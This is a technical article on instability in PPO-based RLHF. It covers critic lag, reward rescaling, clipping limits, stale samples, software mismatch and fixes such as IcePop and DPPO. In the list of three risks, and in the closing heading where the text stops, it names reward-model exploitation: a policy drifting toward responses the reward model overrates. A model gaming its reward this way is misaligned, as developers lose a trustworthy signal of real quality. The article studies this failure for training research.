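# Instability in PPO-based RLHF: shifting training data, reward-model exploitation and drift from the reference model

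## How PPO trains a language model against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores each one, and training makes the kinds of response that score well more likely. The classic version of RLHF does this training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

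*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to tune GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. The method became widely known through InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Most of the settings below come from that paper, which reports them in unusual detail.

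In reinforcement learning terms, the model being trained is the policy, written π. Given a prompt x and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives π(y|x), the probability of that response given the prompt.

### The three stages

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Labelers write good responses to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the pretrained model learns to imitate these responses. The resulting model follows instructions reasonably well. It is the initial policy, and a frozen copy of it becomes the reference model, π_ref.

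The next stage is reward modeling. Writing an ideal answer is hard and comparing two answers is easier, so labelers now rank responses that the models have generated. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts and showed labelers between four and nine responses to each, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model is itself a language model, with the output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, r(x,y). For a pair in which labelers preferred y_w to y_l, its loss is

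loss = −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower.

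The loss depends only on differences between scores, so comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the scale, and a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress this limit in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a cross-validation experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of new labelers with 69.6%. Such a reward model is useful on average, but it gets more than one pair in four wrong even on responses similar to its training data.

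PPO is the last stage. It needs prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) but no new human labels, because the reward model replaces the labelers.

### Four networks

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) lists the need to coordinate four models as one reason PPO is difficult to run at scale.

| Network | What it computes | Usual starting point | Changes during PPO? |
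|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Probabilities of the next token | Supervised fine-tuned model | Yes |
| Reference model | The same probabilities, for comparison | Copy of the supervised fine-tuned model | No |
| Reward model | One score for a finished response | Language model trained on human comparisons | No |
| Critic | Reward still to come, predicted at each token | Reward model | Yes |

The four models need not be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a critic with 6 billion parameters each for every policy, including the one with 175 billion.

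### The penalized reward

PPO does not maximize the reward model's score alone. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a charge for moving away from the reference model, and InstructGPT did the same:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

The logarithm is positive when the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. The divergence is in nats if the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β, which is hard to choose well, sets the penalty per nat.

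The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. The training program can therefore subtract each token's share of the penalty from the reward at that token, while the reward model's score is added only at the end of the response.

Suppose a response has 200 tokens, and the policy's log-probability exceeds the reference model's by an average of 0.05 nats per token. Each token is only about 5% more probable than under the reference model, but the differences add up to 200 × 0.05 = 10 nats, so the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to produce this exact response. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 reward. To offset it, the response must score at least 0.5 higher, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. A 400-token response with the same average shift would have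 a penalty of 1.0, so the same change in style is penalized more in longer responses.

### Advantages and the critic

A reward of 1.2 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.5, but poor on one where it usually gets 2. The critic supplies the baseline for this comparison. At each token position t, it takes the prompt and the partial response, together called the state s_t, and predicts the remaining reward, V(s_t). Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that in RLHF this prediction covers the reward after KL penalties are subtracted.

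The advantage A_t is how much better a sampled token turned out than the critic predicted. The simplest estimate looks one token ahead:

δ_t = R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

R_t is the reward received at token t, usually just the KL penalty, and γ is the discount factor on later rewards, which RLHF normally sets to 1 (no discount). If the critic predicts 0.40 before a token and 0.60 after it, and the token has a KL penalty of 0.01, then δ_t = −0.01 + 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.19. A positive δ_t means the token turned out better than the critic predicted, so its probability should rise.

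An estimate of this kind is only as good as the critic. The opposite approach ignores the critic's later predictions, adds up the rewards the response actually received from that token on, and subtracts V(s_t). It does not depend on the later predictions, but it is noisy, because everything that happened afterwards counts toward the credit of one token. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced, blends the two with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

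A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step estimate, and λ = 1 gives the full sum of observed rewards minus the critic's prediction. Values in between give a less noisy estimate than λ = 1 but introduce some of the critic's error.

The critic learns alongside the policy. Its loss is the squared error (V(s_t) − G_t)², averaged over tokens, where G_t is the total reward from position t onward.

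### The clipped objective

Generating responses is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the model that produced the responses. The version that did produce them is the sampler, π_old. PPO corrects for the mismatch by weighting each token with the ratio of its new probability to its old one,

ρ_t = π(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t),

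where a_t is the sampled token. Maximizing ρ_t A_t without any limit would reward the optimizer for pushing the ratio ever further from 1. Schulman and colleagues therefore proposed to maximize the average over tokens of

min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t ).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearest end of that range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

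Take a token whose ratio has reached 1.5. If its advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant. A small change in the token's probability does not change it, so the gradient vanishes and the token no longer pushes the policy. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.5. This is the unclipped term, which still depends on the policy, so the gradient survives and pushes the probability back down. The same logic runs in reverse for a ratio below the range:

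| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Pushes it down |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Pushes it up |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

Clipping stops a token from contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction, but tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way still contribute.

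*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as removing the incentive to leave the range, which only approximates a hard limit on the size of an update. A ratio can still end up outside the range because all tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token also changes the ratios of the others.

Clipping matters a great deal when many steps use the same data. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any penalty, mainly because of a very bad result on one task. The policies were networks with only two layers of 64 units, so the size of the gap does not carry over to language models.

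### One iteration, step by step

InstructGPT's settings show how the parts fit together.

1. The current policy generates one response to each of 512 prompts. For the rest of the iteration, this version of the policy is the sampler.
2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The reference model computes the probability of every token in the same responses. The difference in log-probability, times β = 0.02, becomes the charge at that token.
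4. The critic predicts the remaining reward at every position, and GAE turns charges, scores and predictions into one advantage per token.
5. The training program splits the batch at random into 8 minibatches of 64 responses. On each, it takes a gradient step that raises the clipped objective for the policy, and updates the critic to reduce its squared error.
6. The program discards the responses. The updated policy becomes the next sampler, and the cycle starts again.

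On the first minibatch of each batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so the clip has no effect. It can take effect only from the second minibatch on, once the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. Ouyang and colleagues made one pass over each batch, while Ziegler and colleagues made four. InstructGPT's full run of 256,000 responses works out to 500 iterations and 4,000 minibatches, and each prompt was used about eight times.

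### Two distances

The clip and the KL penalty both keep the policy close to another model. The clip limits how far the policy moves from the model that generated the samples within one update, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model over the whole run.

Clipping cannot replace the KL penalty, because it limits change relative to the policy that generated the current samples, and that policy is replaced at each iteration. A token's probability can therefore rise by 20% per iteration without ever leaving the permitted range. After ten such iterations, the token is about 6 times as probable as at the start, and after twenty, about 38 times. A run of 500 iterations allows far larger changes.

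The KL penalty cannot replace the clip either. In the form used here, the penalty is part of the reward, and the training program computes it before the gradient steps begin. If those steps move the policy too far, the penalty doesn't reflect the excess until the next batch, when the policy may already be damaged.

The term "KL penalty" has two meanings. In writing on RLHF, it nearly always refers to a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Schulman and colleagues used it for a version of PPO that penalizes divergence from the previous policy, which they tested as an alternative to clipping. Many recent recipes for training models to reason drop the reference-model penalty, as Lambert notes, but keep some form of ratio control.

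### Where the penalized objective leads

The penalized objective has a known best solution. For a given reward and a given β, it is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ).

The policy π* that maximizes the average penalized reward weights each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then divides by the sum of these weighted probabilities, Z(x), so that they sum to one. Collecting the logarithms shows that the average penalized reward of any policy π on a prompt x is β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Only the divergence depends on π. It is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* gives the highest penalized reward.

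*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. Two responses with equal reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after the update, however high its reward.

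Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues stress that this holds even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, so better reward models alone would not prevent it.

The exponential makes the solution very sensitive to reward. At β = 0.05, a reward lead of 0.5 multiplies a response's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. At β = 0.5, the factor would be about 2.7. The factor is the same whether the lead reflects real quality or a mistake by the reward model.

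PPO only approaches this solution. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close it gets on a small, 124-million-parameter model, using a sentiment classifier as a known reward. They estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the length of their main runs, PPO still fell well short of that estimate, but more training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore describes the policy that training approaches, while the policy a run produces also depends on when the developers stop.

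### Two meanings of instability

RLHF has a reputation for being unstable, but the word covers two different failures.

In one kind of instability, the run breaks numerically. Updates become too large, losses jump or diverge, and performance collapses. The unclipped robotics runs are an example. Training a reward model can also be unstable in this way, which is one reason Ouyang and colleagues settled on a reward model with 6 billion parameters after trying 175 billion.

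In the other, the run looks smooth while the responses get worse. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a standard PPO implementation, the training loss converged and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 evaluations did not show matching gains. Monitoring the loss will catch a numerical failure, but detecting a decline in quality requires a measurement that does not come from the reward model.

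Three risks follow from the design of the PPO stage:

- **Non-stationarity:** the policy generates its own training data, so every update changes both the data and the targets that the next update learns from.
- **Reward-model exploitation:** the policy can shift toward responses that the reward model scores too highly, so that the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.
- **Reference drift:** the policy moves away from the model it started as, and can lose fluency, knowledge or the ability to follow instructions on the way.

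## How the policy changes the data it learns from

Most machine learning uses a training set that stays the same from start to finish. PPO has no such set. The prompts come from a fixed collection, but the current policy writes the responses, so the batch at iteration i is a sample from

P(x) π_i(y|x),

where P(x) is the chance of drawing prompt x and π_i is the policy at that iteration. The update replaces π_i with π_{i+1}, and the next batch comes from a different distribution.

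A learning problem is non-stationary if its data or its targets change during training. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) points out that both change in PPO. As the policy improves, it reaches new states, which changes the inputs to both the policy and the critic. Its returns also change, which changes the critic's targets.

In RLHF the states are partial responses. If the policy learns to open with a summary, most responses in each batch will soon do so, and the policy and value networks will both train on text that was rare at the start of training.

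The critic predicts the average reward a partial response will earn when the current policy finishes it, so its target can change as the policy changes, even if the partial response stays the same. For example, a proof might earn a reward of 1 if its ending is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the initial policy correctly finishes a particular half-written proof 30% of the time, the right prediction is 0.3, and it rises to 0.6 if training raises that rate to 60%.

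The scale of the rewards moves as well. The average score rises, and the spread between responses can shrink as they become more alike.

When the reward model, the reference model and the penalty coefficient β are all fixed, the objective does not change during training. Each response keeps the same score, and the same policy maximizes the penalized reward throughout.

In PPO, the learner causes the distribution shift, so its errors affect the data it learns from next. Ordinary distribution shift has an outside cause. For example, a model that forecasts electricity demand gets worse when households install heat pumps. Suppose noise in one PPO batch gives an empty phrase a positive advantage. The phrase becomes more common, so the next batch contains more examples of it. Low scores on those examples then make the phrase less common again, unless the reward model overrates it, in which case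 it spreads further.

### The critic lags behind the policy

The critic learns from responses generated by earlier versions of the policy. Suppose the policy's average reward on a prompt has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, while the critic's prediction has reached only 0.6. An average response now has an advantage of +0.2, as if it were better than average. A response that scores 0.7, below the policy's current average, still has an advantage of +0.1.

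How much this lag harms training depends on the GAE parameter λ. With λ = 1, a token's advantage uses only the value prediction made before that token. That prediction doesn't depend on which token is chosen, so it doesn't affect the average gradient, and the lag adds noise but no bias. With λ below 1, the advantage also uses predictions made after the token, and errors in these can bias the average gradient.

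Many implementations normalize advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. If every advantage is 0.2 too high, so is the mean, and the subtraction removes the error. It cannot remove an error that varies between partial responses. Suppose the policy has improved only on coding prompts, which make up half the tokens in the batch, and the critic's predictions there are 0.4 too low. This raises the batch mean by 0.2, so subtracting it leaves the advantages of coding tokens 0.2 too high and makes those of the other tokens 0.2 too low.

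In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this kind of varying error in long responses. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, starting the critic from a reward model, as InstructGPT did. Responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell. A rule set the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the reward was unlikely to favor short answers. Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to the advantages.

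A reward model learns to score finished responses. When used as a critic, it gave low values to the beginning of a response and higher values as the text neared completion. Before the final reward arrives, and without a KL penalty, the one-step advantage is V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). If V climbs steadily along the response, almost every token gets a positive advantage. These small errors add up in the GAE sum, and the total is largest for early tokens. Yuan and colleagues concluded that this bias toward early tokens led the policy to write shorter responses.

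Their second finding is that when λ is below 1, the final reward's contribution to the critic's target shrinks by a factor of λ for each token of distance from the end. At λ = 0.95, the target for a token 100 positions before the end includes only about 0.6% of the reward. Most of that target comes from the critic's own predictions for later tokens, so when the policy's results change, the targets for early tokens take many updates to reflect the change.

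The remedy is to train the critic on responses from a frozen policy before PPO starts, so that its target stays fixed, and then to compute the critic's targets with λ = 1 during PPO. The policy's advantages keep a λ below 1 to limit noise. The table shows accuracy on American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) problems with a context limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
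| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with critic pre-training | 29.4% |
| PPO with critic pre-training and separate λ values | 41.9% |
| GRPO (no critic) | 35.8% |

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, replaces the critic with a baseline, the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. The same policy generates all of these responses, so the baseline does not lag behind the policy. PPO with a repaired critic still scored higher than GRPO. The 49.0% figure comes from a run with a 16,000-token limit and is not comparable with the 5.6% figure.

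These results show that a bad critic can ruin a run, but they provide less evidence about lag, because pre-training corrects an error that exists before the policy has changed. Pre-training for 100 steps gave better results than 50 or 150. Zheng and colleagues also pre-train the critic in PPO-max, their more stable version of PPO.

### Rescaling the rewards

Zheng and colleagues proposed handling the changing scale of the scores by subtracting a running average from each score and dividing the result by a running standard deviation.

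Dividing rewards by their standard deviation magnifies small differences as the standard deviation shrinks. A gap of 0.1 between two responses stays at 0.1 when the standard deviation is 1, but becomes 0.5 when it falls to 0.2. If the policy has already made the easy improvements by then, much of that gap may be reward-model noise, which now has five times the weight.

If the program divides only the scores by their standard deviation s, rescaling also weakens the KL penalty as s falls. The objective becomes r/s minus β times the divergence, which is equivalent to using a penalty coefficient of βs on the original reward scale. The objective therefore changes as s changes during training. If s falls from 1 to 0.2, the effective penalty drops to a fifth, and the best policy moves further from the reference model.

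Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, used running normalization of the scores when training language models with PPO, and their runs "often diverged suddenly". Normalizing the advantages within each batch worked much better, but it had a similar weakness later in training. It keeps the gradient at roughly the same size, even when the scores stop rising and the gradient should shrink. The gradient then becomes chaotic, and the model slowly gets worse.

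Suppose real differences in quality contribute a standard deviation of 1 to the advantages and independent noise contributes 0.3. Normalization rescales these to 0.96 and 0.29. If the real differences later shrink to 0.1, normalization rescales them to 0.32 and the noise to 0.95, so the update is as large as before but mostly noise.

Kutalev and Markoff recommend stopping early or lowering the learning rate once the average score has risen substantially. They tracked benchmarks such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge) and stopped training when the score on any of them began to fall. Their account is based on practical experience, and they did not directly compare the two kinds of normalization.

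### Small updates can add up to a large move

PPO clips each update relative to the policy that generated the current batch. Because that policy changes at each iteration, clipping does not limit how far the policy moves over the whole run. It moves further when successive updates point in the same direction.

For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so twice the step gives four times the divergence. Distances along a straight line add, and therefore the square roots of the divergences add. Take 300 updates in one direction, each with a root KL of 0.02:

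300 × 0.02 = 6, and 6² = 36 nats.

Each update has a divergence of 0.0004 nats. If the 300 updates point in unrelated directions, the total divergence is about the sum of the individual ones, 0.12 nats. If they all point the same way, the total is 300 times larger, or 36 nats. This can happen when the reward model consistently favors longer answers, for example. The calculation is exact for a normal distribution whose mean moves while its spread stays fixed, but it is only a rough guide for a language model.

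### When the clip fails within an update

The clip can also fail to limit policy changes within an iteration. Moalla and colleagues studied this in PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. They examined the activations of the policy network's last hidden layer, which are the network's internal description of a state. Their main measure, feature rank, is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in those activations.

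The values feeding into this layer grew during training in every task. The rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot setups (four tasks, each with two types of network). Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the four robot tasks. More passes over each batch made the rank fall and performance collapse sooner.

A collapsed policy used the same action probabilities in every state, and most neurons in its last hidden layer were inactive. Its entropy (the randomness of its choices) was still quite high, so checking entropy would not have revealed the collapse.

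The clip acts on each state separately and works well only if an update for one state has little effect on the others. Moalla and colleagues illustrate how this can fail using an example with two states, each described by a single number. Suppose both numbers are positive and the same action has a positive advantage in both states. Once the action's ratio in the first state reaches the limit, the clip removes that state's gradient. The second state's gradient still raises the action's probability in both states, so the first state's ratio continues past the limit. In the full experiments, ratios fell far below the permitted range around the time of collapse.

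Moalla and colleagues added a penalty on changes in the inputs to the hidden layers, which prevented collapse in the two Atari games where they examined it most closely. Resetting the optimizer's accumulated averages after each batch improved the representations but did not always prevent collapse.

The networks in these experiments were small, had no normalization layers, and were not Transformers, the architecture of today's language models. They also started from random weights and trained for much longer than a typical RLHF run. The experiments are a reason to monitor representations in language models, but they are not evidence that RLHF runs fail this way.

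They also do not isolate the effect of changing data. More passes over each batch move the policy further, which makes the next batch more different, but they also add gradient steps and train the policy on older samples. Any of these three effects could speed up the collapse.

### A rival explanation: one reward for the whole response

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute instability to coarse credit assignment. The reward model gives a single score to a response that may contain hundreds of tokens. If the critic's predictions are small compared with that score, almost every token has roughly the same advantage. The update then makes a correct explanation and a wrong date in the same answer both more likely or both less likely.

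Chen and colleagues derive three effects from this. Updates across the response point in a common direction, an error in one score enters the advantage of every token, and longer responses tend to produce larger gradients because they add up more terms of the same sign. None of these effects requires the data to change, so they would appear on the first batch.

However, this argument depends on a weak critic. A good critic assigns different values before and after the wrong date, so the date receives a different advantage from the correct explanation. Coarse credit therefore does more damage when the critic lags, so coarse credit and critic lag overlap as explanations.

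Chen and colleagues' method, S2T-RLHF, divides the reward model's score among sentences. It deletes single words from a sentence and records how the score changes to estimate that sentence's influence. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within set limits. The tests used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and three random seeds. They measured swings as the average change in the PPO objective from one checkpoint to the next.

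| | Steps 0–1,000 | Steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Swings, standard RLHF | 0.0113 ± 0.0337 | 0.0111 ± 0.0256 |
| Swings, S2T-RLHF | 0.0010 ± 0.0130 | 0.0072 ± 0.0136 |
| KL from the reference model, standard RLHF | 0.0041 ± 0.0025 | 0.0052 ± 0.0014 |
| KL from the reference model, S2T-RLHF | 0.0042 ± 0.0014 | 0.0084 ± 0.0029 |

The average swing fell by a factor of eleven early in training but by only about a third later, and the spreads are larger than the averages. S2T-RLHF produced a smoother objective than standard RLHF but ended further from the reference model.

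Assigning credit more finely did not always help. A version that adjusted credit token by token, without the sentence stage, drifted furthest, and it fluctuated most in the early stress tests with higher learning rates. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise in the reward model, whose scores apply to whole responses and mean little for a single token.

The experiment supports the view that coarse credit contributes to instability. It does not show whether coarse credit contributes more than non-stationarity, because Chen and colleagues changed how the reward was divided while the policy generated its own data in every run.

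### Stale samples

After the first gradient step on a batch, PPO is training a policy that differs from the one that generated the samples. In InstructGPT's setup, the policy had already been updated seven times by the time it trained on the eighth minibatch of each batch. Making several passes over the same batch widens the gap.

Asynchronous training further widens the gap between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained. Responses vary greatly in length, especially when an agent uses tools over many turns, so a program that waits for the longest one leaves processors idle. Asynchronous systems avoid this by generating and training at the same time on separate hardware. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a large open-weight model, describes a system in which the generating copy of the policy receives new weights only after a set number of training steps. A long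 response can begin under one version of the policy and end under another.

The ratio ρ_t in the PPO objective corrects for part of this gap. It reweights each token given the text before it, but it does not correct for how likely the new policy is to produce that earlier text. Small differences at each token can therefore compound over a long response.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound on the resulting error. Let T be the maximum response length, ξ the largest possible absolute reward, and D the largest total variation distance between the sampler and the new policy at any partial response. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The true improvement is at least the improvement that the token-by-token objective predicts, minus

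2ξT(T − 1)D².

For rewards between −1 and 1, responses of up to 1,000 tokens and a distance of just 0.001, this term is about 2, the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. Actual errors may be far smaller than this worst case, but it shows why long responses leave less room for stale data. Qi and colleagues also give a bound that uses the average distance and is tighter for long responses.

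Developers handle staleness mostly by limiting it. The GLM-5 system records which versions of the policy wrote each response and discards the response if the oldest version is too far behind the current one. It also resets the optimizer whenever the copy of the policy that generates responses receives new weights, much as Moalla and colleagues did in Atari. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes limiting the age of every token to two training steps. Neither report measures the separate effect of its limit.

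### When training and generation software disagree

Even a new sample can come from a slightly different distribution than the policy being trained. Large RL systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. The ratio on the first minibatch is exactly 1 only if the same program computes both probabilities.

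The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token, and the calculations then diverge from that layer on. GLM-5 had a similar problem in the component that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. With selection routines that could give different results on identical inputs, performance dropped drastically after a few training steps. Switching to a slower routine that always gives the same result fixed the problem.

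Two ratios now matter. The update ratio compares the new policy with the old one, both computed by the training software, and PPO's clip acts on it. The mismatch ratio compares the old policy's probability under the training software, p, with its probability under the generation software. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the mismatch ratio m as

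m = p + (1 − p)e^d,

where d is the difference between the token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), in the two programs. If the training software gives a token twice the odds, then e^d = 2. For a token with p = 0.1, the ratio is 1.9. For one with p = 0.99, it is only 1.01. The same disagreement has a large effect on the ratio of an unlikely token and almost none on that of a likely one.

Multiplying each token's gradient by m corrects its probability on average, but a few tokens have enormous ratios. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that the exact correction raised their upper bound on gradient error more than twentyfold. Tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in the ratios.

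### Leaving out unreliable tokens with IcePop

IcePop discards tokens on which the two programs disagree too much. It multiplies a token's gradient by the mismatch ratio when the ratio is within a set range, and by zero otherwise. GLM-5's developers used a range from 1/2 to 2 and kept PPO's clip on the update ratio. They also removed the KL penalty to speed up training.

The first tests appear in *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on Ring-1T, a trillion-parameter reasoning model. Without IcePop, the gradients and the gap between the two programs grew rapidly during training. With it, the gap stayed much smaller and training was stable.

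Yu and colleagues later compared several corrections on three mixture-of-experts models, with three training runs for each combination. They trained all the models on GSM8K, and the figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Their own method, calibrated importance sampling, caps only ratios above 1, with a tighter cap for tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
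|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Ratio with a fixed cap | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

IcePop's gain of 3.2 points on Qwen1.5-MoE is much larger than the variation between runs. Its gains on the other two models are below one point, close to that variation. Training without correction still improved all three averages, so this comparison measures lost accuracy more than collapse.

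A badly chosen cap on the probability ratio can be worse than no cap. When Yu and colleagues capped the ratio at 1.13 for every token on Qwen1.5-MoE, average accuracy fell to 8.88, far below that of the untrained model. The low cap mainly affected unlikely tokens.

### Measuring the distance differently with DPPO

Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% has moved, but the ratio is 0.81, which is within PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping therefore blocks many harmless updates to rare tokens while allowing large changes to common ones.

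Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO) estimates the distance between the sampler's distribution and the new policy's. The simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. DPPO drops a token's gradient if the distance is above a threshold and the update would increase it. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO changes only how PPO measures distance.

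Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should approach 100% accuracy on these problems, and DPPO did. Methods that corrected the ratios but didn't limit how far the policy could move collapsed, even at very low learning rates.

The policy's movement also has to be measured from the probabilities that the generation software actually used. Some systems instead recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software and measure from those. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to DPPO, the gap between the two programs' probabilities grew and performance collapsed.

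A search for the smallest intervention that would rescue an unstable run found that it was enough to block updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more in responses with a negative advantage. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. Blocking only drops of 0.8 or more did not prevent collapse. In this setting, a very small number of large drops in the probability of likely tokens caused the failure, and an average over all tokens could easily hide them.

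In larger experiments, with 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, DPPO learned faster than the alternatives and remained stable where several of them broke down. All the stability tests used problems with checkable answers, and none used a critic. Two other experiments used a learned reward model, as RLHF does, and DPPO reached a higher proxy reward than GRPO in both. A higher proxy reward does not prove that the responses are better, but one of the resulting models also had a length-adjusted win rate of about 81% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the responses.

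Neither Yu and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues compared IcePop with DPPO, so their experiments do not show which works better. IcePop addresses only differences between programs and relies on the clip to limit policy updates, while DPPO limits the total distance from the sampler, whatever its cause.

### Fresh samples also protect the policy

The evidence on stale samples suggests that PPO would not be safer if its data stopped changing. Responses from the initial policy contain few of the mistakes that a much later policy makes, so the later policy cannot learn from them to avoid those mistakes. Fresh responses from the current policy contain its mistakes in proportion to how often it makes them.

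Kutalev and Markoff provide some indirect evidence. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Human evaluators then compared the trained model with the original on ten types of task.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Wins for the trained model | Task types that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
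| Responses mostly unlike the model's own | about 200,000 | 57% | Several |
| Responses selected to resemble the model's own | about 380,000 | 64% | 2, slightly |
| The model's own responses | about 11,000 | 64% | None |

Training on the smallest dataset, whose responses came from the initial model, worked as well overall as training on one 35 times its size and did no measurable harm on any task type. Its labels were also cleaner, because Kutalev and Markoff kept only pairs on which three people agreed, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole difference. The experiment supports training a model on its own output, but the responses were not refreshed during training, so it does not test the effect of continually generating new ones, as PPO does. On-policy training also tends to cause less forgetting than training on text from other sources.

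A direct test would compare fresh and stale responses in PPO while keeping the number of gradient steps, the critic and the reward model the same. None of the experiments described here does this. Together, they suggest that instability comes more from components that are out of date than from the changing data itself: a critic that predicts an earlier policy's results, a scale that no longer fits the scores, or samples from an earlier policy.

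Errors in the reward model are harder to correct because standard PPO keeps that model fixed. Fresh samples can correct a noisy advantage estimate or an outdated prediction, but the same reward model scores every new batch, so its errors recur unless developers retrain it on new comparisons.

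## How the policy finds responses the reward model misjudges

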